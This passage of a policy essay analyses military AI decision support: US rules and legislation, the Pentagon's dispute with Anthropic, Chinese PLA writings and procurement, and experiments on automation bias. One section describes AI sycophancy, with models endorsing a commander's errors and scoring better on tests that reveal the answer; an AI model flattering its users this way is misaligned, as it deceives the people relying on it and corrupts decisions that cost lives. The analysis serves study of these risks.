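A defender of the present rules could argue that they already cover every attack, whatever tools the staff used, because the commander who approves a strike is responsible for it and must verify the target as far as feasible. The defender could add that maps and informants can also mislead a commander, yet nobody proposes that three senior officials approve their use. The department's AI principles, adopted in 2020, also apply to AI outside weapons. They require staff to remain responsible for the AI and to test it for defined uses throughout its life. Congress has also provided for a team to develop a standard way of assessing the department's AI models.

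This reply is right that decision support is subject to law. But command responsibility falls on a person who may have no way to find out the software's error rate in that place and that week. Unlike a bad informant, who may be wrong about one house, a bad algorithm can repeat one mistake across a thousand proposals before anyone notices.

Adding decision-support systems to the semi-autonomous category would subject them to the rules on testing, training and controls, but not to senior review, from which semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also propose naming one person as accountable for each attack that involves AI-generated targets, keeping readable logs of the model's reasoning, and requiring legal reviews of the software. Under their proposal, operators would have to review each proposed target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle, so the department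 would have to hire many more reviewers or accept fewer targets.

### The drive to adopt AI faster

The AI acceleration strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 covers an area the directive leaves out. Under a project called Agent Network, the department is to develop AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Battle management means directing forces in combat, for example by matching aircraft to targets, and the Air Force has already tested software that proposes such plans. In June, President Trump also told the military and the national security agencies to speed up their use of AI, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026).

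Hegseth also wants a separate headquarters for autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands direct operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, and this one is meant to unite the Pentagon's drone efforts. Two months later, the planners issued guidance with a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

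A new command would not in itself loosen the rules on human judgment. Directive 3000.09 already requires combatant commanders to get approval before they use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside its exemption. A commander whose job is to expand the use of drones would therefore also have to enforce those limits.

### What Congress may add

The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed turning much of this policy into law when it finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. Where the directive requires designs that allow appropriate human judgment, the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" it. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would also need:

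- human supervision, with a way to intervene or end an attack and a fail-safe that gives operators manual control;
- monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of the data and logic behind each selection of a target.

The department would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also write the existing weapons reviews into law and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The United States and China made a pledge on that subject in 2024.

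The record-keeping matters most for decision support, because it would let investigators see why software proposed a target and compare that with what the reviewer knew. The committee's framework covers military AI as well as autonomous weapons, so it could narrow the gap that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe. Its effect on that gap would depend on which systems the Pentagon applied it to.

The draft largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. It relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to show that weapons work against an adapting enemy, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

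The text mostly follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. It also borrows from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, whose provision would keep authority over lethal force with humans (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed banning AI from nuclear targeting too, but the committee left that out. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to put strong safeguards in the final act. Congress had not passed the act by early December, so the committee's clauses do not yet bind anyone.

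### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tried to set a stricter limit by contract. It was one of four AI companies that won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. Anthropic allowed many national security uses but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to include the words "any lawful use" in its AI contracts.

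According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and in March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk.

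The wording mattered because US policy permits autonomous weapons. Under "any lawful use", the Pentagon could have put Claude in such a weapon once officials had approved it or waived the review. Anthropic's terms would have prevented that, but their ban on autonomous warfare did not stop Claude from helping to rank targets for a person to approve. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any comparable model, in an autonomous weapon. The dispute over autonomous weapons was mainly about future uses and who should control them.

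Todd Blanche made the government's case in a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. He wrote that the military needs full access to a model that is part of its sensitive systems, and that operational control belongs to the president and the department, not to a technology company. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, pointed out that Anthropic could alter Claude's guardrails and its weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. To him, this raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and said it had no back door or remote "kill switch".

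Anthropic's case rests on reliability and civil liberties. Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, but said that today's most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous ones. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company also regards mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Anthropic worried that a model would attack the wrong people, while the Pentagon worried that one would refuse or shut down mid-operation.

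Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have split. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's supporting record as "slim". The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

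On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law covers a supplier's power to deny a product's functions, whatever the supplier's motives, and said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". The point about the kill switch did not persuade the majority, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deliberate subversion and not at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

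Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The designation under the 2018 law stands in the meantime.

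Neither ruling settles whether a model like Claude could safely run an autonomous weapon. Realistic tests could help answer that question, but they would not resolve the Pentagon's other objection, because a government might reject a supplier's veto over military operations even if the supplier were right about the technology.

### From the texts to practice

Policy documents are much better evidence of what leaders permit and whose signature they require than of what officers do. Even the senior review is hard for outsiders to trace. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 finding by congressional researchers that, seven years after the first directive, no weapon was known to have gone through this review. Asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. The directive's text is consistent with several possible explanations: nobody had proposed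 a weapon that needed review, the exemptions covered every proposal, or the reviews were secret.

The secretary must now report to the congressional defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the United States has approved and deployed. This requirement covers weapons, but much of the delegation to AI so far has been in decision support. Directive 3000.09 does not require a headquarters to record how long officers spent on each target that Maven proposed in the Iran war, or how many proposals they rejected.

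## What Chinese military writings and procurement show

Outsiders know even less about how officers in the PLA, China's armed forces, use such software. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) concludes that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has built AI into its forces, because reliable information is too scarce. Most of the public evidence comes from what the PLA chooses to print in its newspapers and journals and what it asks companies to build. These documents show much of why Chinese leaders want to automate parts of command, and some of why they hesitate.

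### An army without a recent war

The PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. By January 2026 only two of its top leaders had substantial operational experience, and that month the defence ministry announced investigations into both. In 2022 Xi Jinping, the Communist Party's leader, appointed six people to the Central Military Commission, which he chairs and which commands the PLA. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports that five of them were no longer on the commission by August 2026. The sixth made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field.

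Doubts about Chinese officers are older than these purges. From 2015, military leaders, including Xi, began to complain of the "five incapables". According to Kania (2025), in *Command Confrontation*, the complaint was that some commanders could not:

- judge a situation;
- understand what higher authorities intend;
- make operational decisions;
- deploy troops;
- deal with unexpected events.

The slogan is used to encourage harder training, not to measure how many officers fail. Kania thinks a decade of more realistic exercises, with specialised units playing the enemy, has brought real progress, although PLA commentators still admit that the problem is not fully resolved.

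The five incapables are mostly about competence, whereas Hill and Gerras expect American officers' intuition to mislead them in predictable ways. An officer who cannot read a situation may err in any direction, which is closer to noise than to bias. Software could plausibly help such an officer by putting all the reports on one map and proposing several plans to choose from. It would probably help least with unexpected events, because nobody has good data on them.

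The PLA also hopes that simulation can substitute for experience. PLA Daily's *用AI思维促进实战实训* (2026), an article on using AI in combat training, describes a fighter pilot who sees flight data and a tactical assessment immediately after a virtual dogfight. Such prompt feedback is one of Kahneman's conditions for reliable intuition. According to Nouwens, simulation is also meant to produce training data for a future AI system that would help to command.

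Officers and software risk learning the same mistakes. If a simulator's designers assume that an enemy brigade stops fighting once it has lost 30 per cent of its vehicles, officers who train on the simulator will come to expect this, and a program trained on its records will predict it. If a real brigade fights on, the program's advice will match the officer's instinct and both will be wrong. Kania reports that PLA wargaming experts know a real battlefield is much more complex and uncertain than a simulated one. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* goes further and predicts failure if the PLA relies on tactics generated by algorithms and its enemies do something unexpected.

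### Intelligentized warfare and the "command brain"

PLA theorists divide military modernisation into three stages. The first, mechanisation, adds advanced machinery, and the second, "informatization", adds networks and data. In the third, "intelligentized warfare", AI shapes how forces sense the battlefield, make decisions and use weapons. The PLA is still working on the second and third stages together.

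Interest in automated command grew after 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat leading human players at the board game Go and set off a debate inside the PLA. National plans have endorsed AI support for command decisions since 2017. PLA writers often treat this change as unavoidable. PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), an October article on the course of intelligentization, opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new technology forces changes in how armies fight, often against their commanders' will.

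The idea fits the PLA's doctrine of "system destruction", under which it expects to win by paralysing an enemy through strikes on the sensors, communications and headquarters that hold the enemy's forces together. To do that, a commander has to know which of several thousand possible targets matters most at that moment. In the example of the truck under the trees, a vision model only has to recognise a launcher. A system for choosing weak points would also have to work out whether destroying the launcher would hurt the enemy more than destroying a radar 50 kilometres away, and whether that would still be true in an hour.

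Chinese researchers call the ultimate version of such a system a "command brain". Nouwens considers it a distant prospect and lists obstacles that PLA researchers themselves see, including political risk, bias, unreliability and a shortage of trustworthy data and skilled people. Publicly known work is more modest. Kania describes software for matching weapons to targets, advertised by a start-up called Starsee; proposals to use several language-model agents together in a command system; and programs that play wargames, such as the National University of Defense Technology's War Skull.

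Writers in the journal *China Military Science* disagree about how much to delegate to AI. A major general who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University wrote that algorithms should produce optimal plans and that AI should automate decisions in real time, according to Сизов (2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, a Ukrainian news report. Scholars writing in the same journal wanted algorithms to help commanders process information and develop their own plans.

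By automating decisions in real time, the general could have meant letting software fire at an incoming missile, which many navies have allowed for decades, or going much further and letting it run a campaign. His words were also translated from Chinese into Ukrainian and then into English, and a small change in meaning along the way could have turned "assist" into "automate".

Chinese officials also emphasise different things at different times. In March 2026, a spokesman quoted in the Chinese Ministry of National Defense's *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* criticised the United States for letting algorithms hold power over life and death. In April, after AI had helped US forces in the Iran war, a Chinese military commentary called it "inevitable" and necessary for the PLA to embrace the technology, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Loosley (2026), *China's military mouthpiece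 said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"*. The two positions are compatible, since a military can embrace AI and still keep people in charge of killing, but either one alone would give a misleading picture of Chinese policy.

### More than 9,000 requests to industry

Procurement documents are less open to this problem because their main purpose is to get something built. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keywords and a language model to find the requests, and used the model to translate them. They then read a large subset themselves and checked the original Chinese for the requests they analysed.

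The figure of 9,000 covers far more than command. It includes drones, virtual-reality equipment, factory robots and data storage. The researchers chose not to count how many requests concerned decision support, because many documents were too vague or covered several tasks at once. Those they describe include:

- a system to predict the future course of certain kinds of events from news and other public sources;
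- planning support for operational-level commanders responding to major international or domestic events;
- software that automatically links intelligence from several sources according to a target's location;
- a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking. The PLA wanted software to pick out camouflaged soldiers, identify submarines from sonar, and help missiles tell targets from background clutter. A few requests were for assessing damage after a strike. This resembles American practice, in which the military uses software mostly before anyone decides whether to attack. But the requests do not show that the PLA keeps a person in the later steps, because it might reserve its most sensitive projects for classified contracts.

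A request proves that some part of the PLA wanted a product and would consider paying for it, but not that a company delivered it, that it worked, or that any unit uses it. Most of the budgets were small and many deadlines were three to six months away, so Probasco and colleagues think that many of the requests were for prototypes and that the PLA expected some to fail. They found no requests for major weapons. These requests may even suggest that the PLA lacks the capabilities, since an army does not usually advertise for something it already has.

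Translation adds some uncertainty because the Chinese word 目标 can mean either a target for a missile or an object that a camera should detect. The researchers warn that some requests for "target detection" in space may concern ordinary surveillance. The documents are no longer online, and the researchers do not cite individual requests because of their sensitivity, so other scholars cannot easily check how the researchers interpreted them.

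The study's explanation of the PLA's motives is less certain than its description of the requests. CSET's summary states that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps, but elsewhere the study says only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in them for that reason. The five incapables make this motive plausible. But every large military is buying similar software, including some that trust their officers, and the PLA might make the same requests simply because it has too much data to read.

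Probasco and colleagues fear that if Chinese leaders come to rely on forecasting software that analyzes world news, Washington will find it harder to send signals that Beijing understands. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends that the United States plant false indicators in public sources to mislead Chinese models. That might help in a war, but in a crisis it could cause the same models to misclassify a defensive American move as preparation for an attack.

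### Why PLA Daily insists on commanders

PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, has said for years that machines will not take over command. It says AI may sort data, draft options and save time, but the commander makes the final decision and answers for it. Its usual reason is that only a human can bear the risk and responsibility of war. Schwarz and Renic object to autonomous weapons on similar grounds, but they focus on the moral weight of killing rather than, as PLA Daily does, on the chain of command.

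Lim measured how often the newspaper makes this promise by searching more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for combinations of Chinese keywords. He found 45 articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025 that explicitly left the final decision to a human commander when forces use AI. Lim infers that the more the newspaper writes about intelligent warfare, the more it insists that a human make the final decision. Most of the increase, however, comes from the growth in coverage. The number of articles mentioning AI or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share containing the promise rose only from about 4.7 per cent to 6.1 per cent.

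The count shows what the leadership is willing to print repeatedly. Lim points out that it cannot show what officers believe or do, because nothing appears in the paper without authorisation. A keyword search can also miss unusual phrasings or count sentences that merely quote the slogan.

PLA Daily seldom defends human command as a way to preserve Party control. Lim found that its arguments about commanders and the battlefield outnumbered those about Party control by well over 20 to one. He cautions that professional language can serve political ends, so the ratio is weak evidence about motives. Party control could still be a reason for restraint, because the PLA belongs to the Communist Party, which can promote, watch and punish an officer but not an algorithm. Nouwens lists political risk among the obstacles to AI command.

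Unreliable data is a more practical reason for restraint. About 340 of the articles in Lim's collection link AI to training data quality, and some are technically sophisticated. One warns that a model trained on skewed data may direct fire at secondary targets. PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026), a November article on uncertainty in intelligentized command, argues that technology has hidden uncertainty in every link of the command chain rather than removing it. A commander looking at a clear map may therefore not realise how many guesses went into it.

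Lim adds that officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a strong motive to report only good news, which is another source of bad data. Suppose a brigade has 100 launchers, of which 60 work, but its commander reports that 90 do. If planning software then gives the brigade a task that needs 80 launchers, the plan will be 20 launchers short, however good the algorithm is. The Central Military Commission knows that false reporting happens, because its disciplinary rules of late 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". But in well over a hundred of the newspaper's articles that discuss AI alongside data integrity, Lim found none that connected pressure on officers with corrupted data for military AI.

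The absence may mean only that nobody can publish such a criticism of Xi's purges. Officers could still see the problem and work on it privately. Lim replies that an army will struggle to correct a fault it cannot discuss in print, which seems fair, although classified reports could allow some discussion.

False reporting affects some systems much more than others. Software that estimates whether an army can cross a strait depends on thousands of readiness reports, while a vision model used to find launchers in drone video depends on none. The data problem is therefore worst at the highest levels of command, where PLA researchers hope to install a command brain.

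### A machine that agrees with its commander

On 9 June 2026, PLA Daily warned about AI "sycophancy", the tendency of a model to tell its users what they want to hear, even if that means endorsing an obvious error. Liu reports in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, for the South China Morning Post, that the article called this tendency a "severe threat" now that the military relies more on automated systems, and far more dangerous in war than in daily life. The article said sycophancy would erode the reasoning behind operations, the quality of command decisions, and the ability of people and machines to work together.

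The article blamed the way developers train the models, including their use of human feedback. Developers ask people to rate a language model's answers and then train the model to produce answers like those with high ratings. People tend to give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so the model learns to agree.

According to the article, in a headquarters this would strengthen users' prejudices and enclose them in "information cocoons", where they meet only what they already believe. A model might also distort its assessment and leave out alternatives to justify a choice that a commander had already made. The article said the military is rapidly adopting generative AI in command and control, intelligence assessment and wargaming. It predicted more tactical and strategic miscalculations, more losses and more collateral damage, and called for action to prevent them.

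A made-up example shows how much harm this could do. A commander is 70 per cent sure that a truck is a launcher and asks a language model to assess the evidence. An honest model calls 90 per cent of real launchers launchers, and makes the same call for 10 per cent of harmless trucks. If *a* and *b* stand for those two rates, then after the model agrees, the commander's confidence should be

0.7*a* / (0.7*a* + 0.3*b*).

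| Illustrative model | *a* | *b* | Justified confidence after it agrees | Harmless trucks it warns about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.90 | 0.10 | 95% | 90% |
| Simply agrees half the time, otherwise honest | 0.95 | 0.55 | 80% | 45% |
| Always agrees | 1.00 | 1.00 | 70% | 0% |

A model that always agrees gives the commander no information, so the commander's confidence should stay at 70 per cent. But a commander who believes the model is honest will feel 95 per cent sure. A tool meant to correct confirmation bias has then strengthened it, and has made the commander's judgement falsely appear to have been independently checked.

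The half-sycophantic model also recognises 95 per cent of real launchers, against 90 per cent for the honest one. Testers who know the right answer and reveal it to the model would therefore think the half-sycophantic one better. It does worse only when the user is wrong, which is when a commander most needs the advice.

The warning applies mainly to systems that have information about their user's opinions, such as a language model in a conversation. A vision model that scans video for trucks has no access to the commander's opinion, so it cannot adjust its output to match. But if a language model then summarises the detections for a commander who has asked for proof of a launcher, sycophancy can affect the summary.

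*Digital Yes-Men* (2025), a paper in the journal *Global Policy*, examined sycophantic military AI a year before the PLA Daily article and treated it as a risk for armed forces in general. Liu mentions no Chinese incident or trial behind the article, so it is better evidence of what PLA writers worry about than of how often Chinese systems flatter their users. If Lim is right that PLA subordinates already have good reason to agree with their superiors, the worry is especially apt for the PLA. A commander could get the same mistaken view from the staff and the software, and take the software's output as confirmation of the staff's advice.

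### Does central command encourage delegation?

Outside analysts disagree about whether a leader who wants tight control will hand more decisions to AI or fewer. In a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argued that China's leaders do not fully trust their chain of command and may turn to decision-support systems to make up for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. Nouwens suggests that disloyalty could be another reason. If corruption persists among senior officers, the leadership could seek AI command as a way around people it cannot rely on. On this view, a leader who wants tight control will find AI more appealing because software does not take bribes or form factions.

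Lim accepts that Xi may be making such a bet but doubts that it will work, partly because PLA Daily, the military's own newspaper, has rejected the idea of replacing commanders for nearly a decade. If substitution is happening, he argues, Xi is imposing it on an institution that has publicly opposed it. This argument is hard to accept as it stands because PLA Daily is the organ of a commission that Xi chairs, which formally makes its promises about human command his too. Those promises could come from officers defending their profession, or from a leadership reassuring officers whose authority it means to reduce. Lim's point about corrupted data is stronger because it does not depend on whether anyone is sincere.

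The Foreign Policy Research Institute writes as if the PLA already depends on AI, and argues that top-down command will make this worse because it leaves officers little freedom to adapt. But neither Nouwens nor Probasco and colleagues found enough evidence to say how widely the PLA uses these systems. Kania also describes a less rigid command structure. Chinese doctrine centralises command at the strategic level but asks front-line commanders to show "subjective initiative", and the PLA appears to train for both. She found Chinese debates about human control "relatively pragmatic" compared with those in the United States and NATO. PLA writers asked which arrangement would bring an advantage, and did not treat traditional human control as an absolute requirement.

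Where the software is used explains part of the disagreement. A program at headquarters that directs 80 aircraft moves decisions upward, away from junior officers, so a leader who distrusts those officers should welcome it. A drone that picks its own targets after losing its radio link takes decisions away from headquarters, and the same leader might well forbid it unless jamming left no other way to fight. Central control could therefore make the PLA keener than the US military on AI in headquarters but warier of weapons that choose their own targets. This is an inference from the PLA's structure, and no published Chinese rule confirms it.

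Even with a person formally in the loop, central control may affect how freely that person can reject the software's plan. A Chinese officer who rejects a plan from software that superiors have endorsed risks blame if the officer's own plan fails, but an officer who accepts it can share the blame if it fails. Officers elsewhere face a milder version of this choice. Records of how often PLA commanders overrule their systems in exercises, and what happens to them afterwards, would be far better evidence of human control than more published assurances.

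## Experiments on how people use machine advice

Armies rarely publish records of how often officers overrule their software, so researchers study the choice in experiments. In a typical experiment, a participant judges a possible target, gets an opinion from a machine or a human adviser, and makes a final decision. The results vary widely. West Point cadets changed their answers in roughly one round in 15. In an online drone simulation, people reversed their judgment two-thirds of the time when a robot disagreed with them, although the robot's advice was random. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers counted, and much of the rest from whether people could check the advice.

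### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten test rounds, in which they saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds. They gave an answer, saw a recommendation, and then kept or changed their answer. In some rounds they received no advice and their first answer stood.

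The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and whether its advice was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested and trained.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's background in AI, using a short quiz and questions about their experience with the technology and exposure to it. Using a statistical model, they estimated that when the adviser was an AI, people with no background had a 20 per cent chance of changing an answer, compared with 25 per cent for people in the middle of the scale and 16 per cent for people at the top. People who knew a little about AI were thus the most willing to follow it, and Horowitz and Kahn compare this curve to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in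 which beginners overestimate their own competence.

The top end of the curve is less certain than the rest. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly. In the model, the odds of changing an answer are proportional to

exp(1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²),

where *x* is the background score, from 0 to 1. Starting from 20 per cent at *x* = 0, this formula reaches 16 per cent only at *x* = 1, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.9. At 0.9 it gives about 19 per cent. The drop from the peak is therefore about six percentage points among real participants, and three-quarters of them scored below about 0.31, so few people were available to measure it.

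Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake. Participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is close to guessing has good reason to follow an algorithm described as thoroughly tested. The curve measures reliance on AI, and calling its peak "over-trust" assumes that people there relied on AI more than they should have.

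One of Horowitz and Kahn's results concerns the quality of people's choices. Among people who had done badly when practising the task, they counted how often a change prompted by the AI corrected a mistake and how often it spoiled a right answer. About half of the changes were corrections among those who knew least about AI, compared with nearly 70 per cent among those who knew most. Knowledge of AI seems to have helped these people judge when to follow its advice.

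Skill at the task also mattered. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly changed their answers in 18 per cent of rounds with AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who had identified none.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same ten timed rounds to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

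| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| – from an adviser described as well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| – from an adviser still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| – from an AI | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| – from a human analyst | 6.1% | 11.1% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to right AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

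The article's summary statistics show higher overall rates of changing answers, 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, but the article does not explain why these rates are higher. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers about three-fifths as often as civilians.

Cadets took more notice of an adviser when it was described as well tested, while the description made little difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of calibrated trust. But the researchers had randomised the advice, so the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other one. The cadets had matched their trust to a label, which works only if the label is accurate in the conditions where the adviser is used.

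The study's most solid finding is that cadets resisted wrong advice more than civilians did. It comes from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check it against a guide. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets would follow it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

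The similar figures for correct advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count a participant who does not switch to correct advice as showing algorithm aversion. But their percentages appear to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the participant had already given the answer the AI then recommended and so had no reason to switch.

A rough adjustment suggests that the cadets refused about half of the corrections they were offered, and civilians about 80 per cent. The cadets played 516 of these rounds, so if half the advice was right, they received right advice about 258 times. They had identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly during practice. If they did as well here, about 59 of those 258 first answers were wrong. The cadets kept their first answer in 229 of the 258 rounds, so they changed about 29. The estimate for civilians uses the same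 calculation and their practice score of 52 per cent.

On these assumptions, the cadets were better than civilians at both accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. The estimate is fragile, because time pressure probably made the cadets' first answers worse than in practice. If only 65 per cent of those answers were right, the cadets refused 68 per cent of corrections. Still, the published figures do not establish that the two groups were equally averse to algorithms.

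### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's education, which includes AI training for every cadet, may explain the results, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft, so they could reject bad advice without needing AI training. They got 77 per cent right in practice, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance.

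After the researchers adjusted for practice scores, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 60 per cent lower. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, so the adjustment probably didn't remove all of the difference in skill. The same analysis found that people with more AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice, after adjusting for whether they were cadets, which counts against AI education as the explanation. General training in making decisions could still have helped the cadets.

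The surveys were also three years apart, with the civilians answering in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is fair, but people's willingness to trust an AI adviser could have changed considerably in those years, especially since the civilians were young people with some university education, who were among the most likely to have taken up chatbots. The cadets were also 72 per cent male and the civilians 43 per cent, and the civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part.

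The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the finding, since the researchers did not train anyone. To test the claim directly, researchers could give an AI course to randomly chosen cadets and compare them with the rest. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

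### Approving a strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, asked people whether to attack, whereas the aircraft experiments asked them to identify an object. The researchers built a replica of a real AI decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the plan was for participants to assess intelligence from either AI or human analysts about a target.

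*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when human intelligence officers had supplied the information than when a machine had, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars have too often assumed that officers will approve a machine's proposals without scrutiny, and have ignored research showing that people are reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

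The experiments are good evidence against the claim that military personnel always defer more to software than to people. They are weaker evidence about automation bias, because whether people trust software too much depends on how accurate it is. For example, officers might approve 90 per cent of the strikes that human analysts propose and 80 per cent of those that software proposes, when only 60 per cent of each are sound. These officers would trust the software less than the human analysts, but still too much.

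Distrust of the software is likewise a bias only if the software deserved more trust. An officer who hesitates over an AI recommendation because many civilians might die could be making an error or taking the precautions that the law of war requires.

According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations of the AI's output reduced this distrust and led to "more thoughtful evaluations". But less distrust does not necessarily mean better decisions. In the made-up figures below, software proposes 100 strikes, 90 sound and 10 mistaken. Officers approve 60 of them without an explanation and 80 with one.

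| Illustrative case | Sound strikes approved | Mistaken strikes approved | Share of approvals that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54 | 6 | 10% |
| The explanation helps officers spot mistakes | 78 | 2 | 2.5% |
| The explanation only reassures them | 72 | 8 | 10% |

Both explanations raise approvals by the same amount, so a study that recorded only approvals could not tell them apart. The reassuring explanation leads to two more mistaken strikes than giving no explanation. To find out which kind of explanation they have, researchers need to include proposals they know to be wrong, as the aircraft experiments did. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort can increase misplaced trust.

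An explanation also contains only the evidence the software has selected. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, the second Israeli experiment gave participants three pieces of source data. An officer who reads three reports of a missile launcher cannot tell from them whether the software left out a fourth that described a water tanker.

The same reader found in the study's tables that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful toward the adversary approved more strikes. If so, the participants brought their own biases to the decision. A decision-support system leaves the final choice to a person, who may feel anger that Arkin's robots would not.

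### When people can see for themselves

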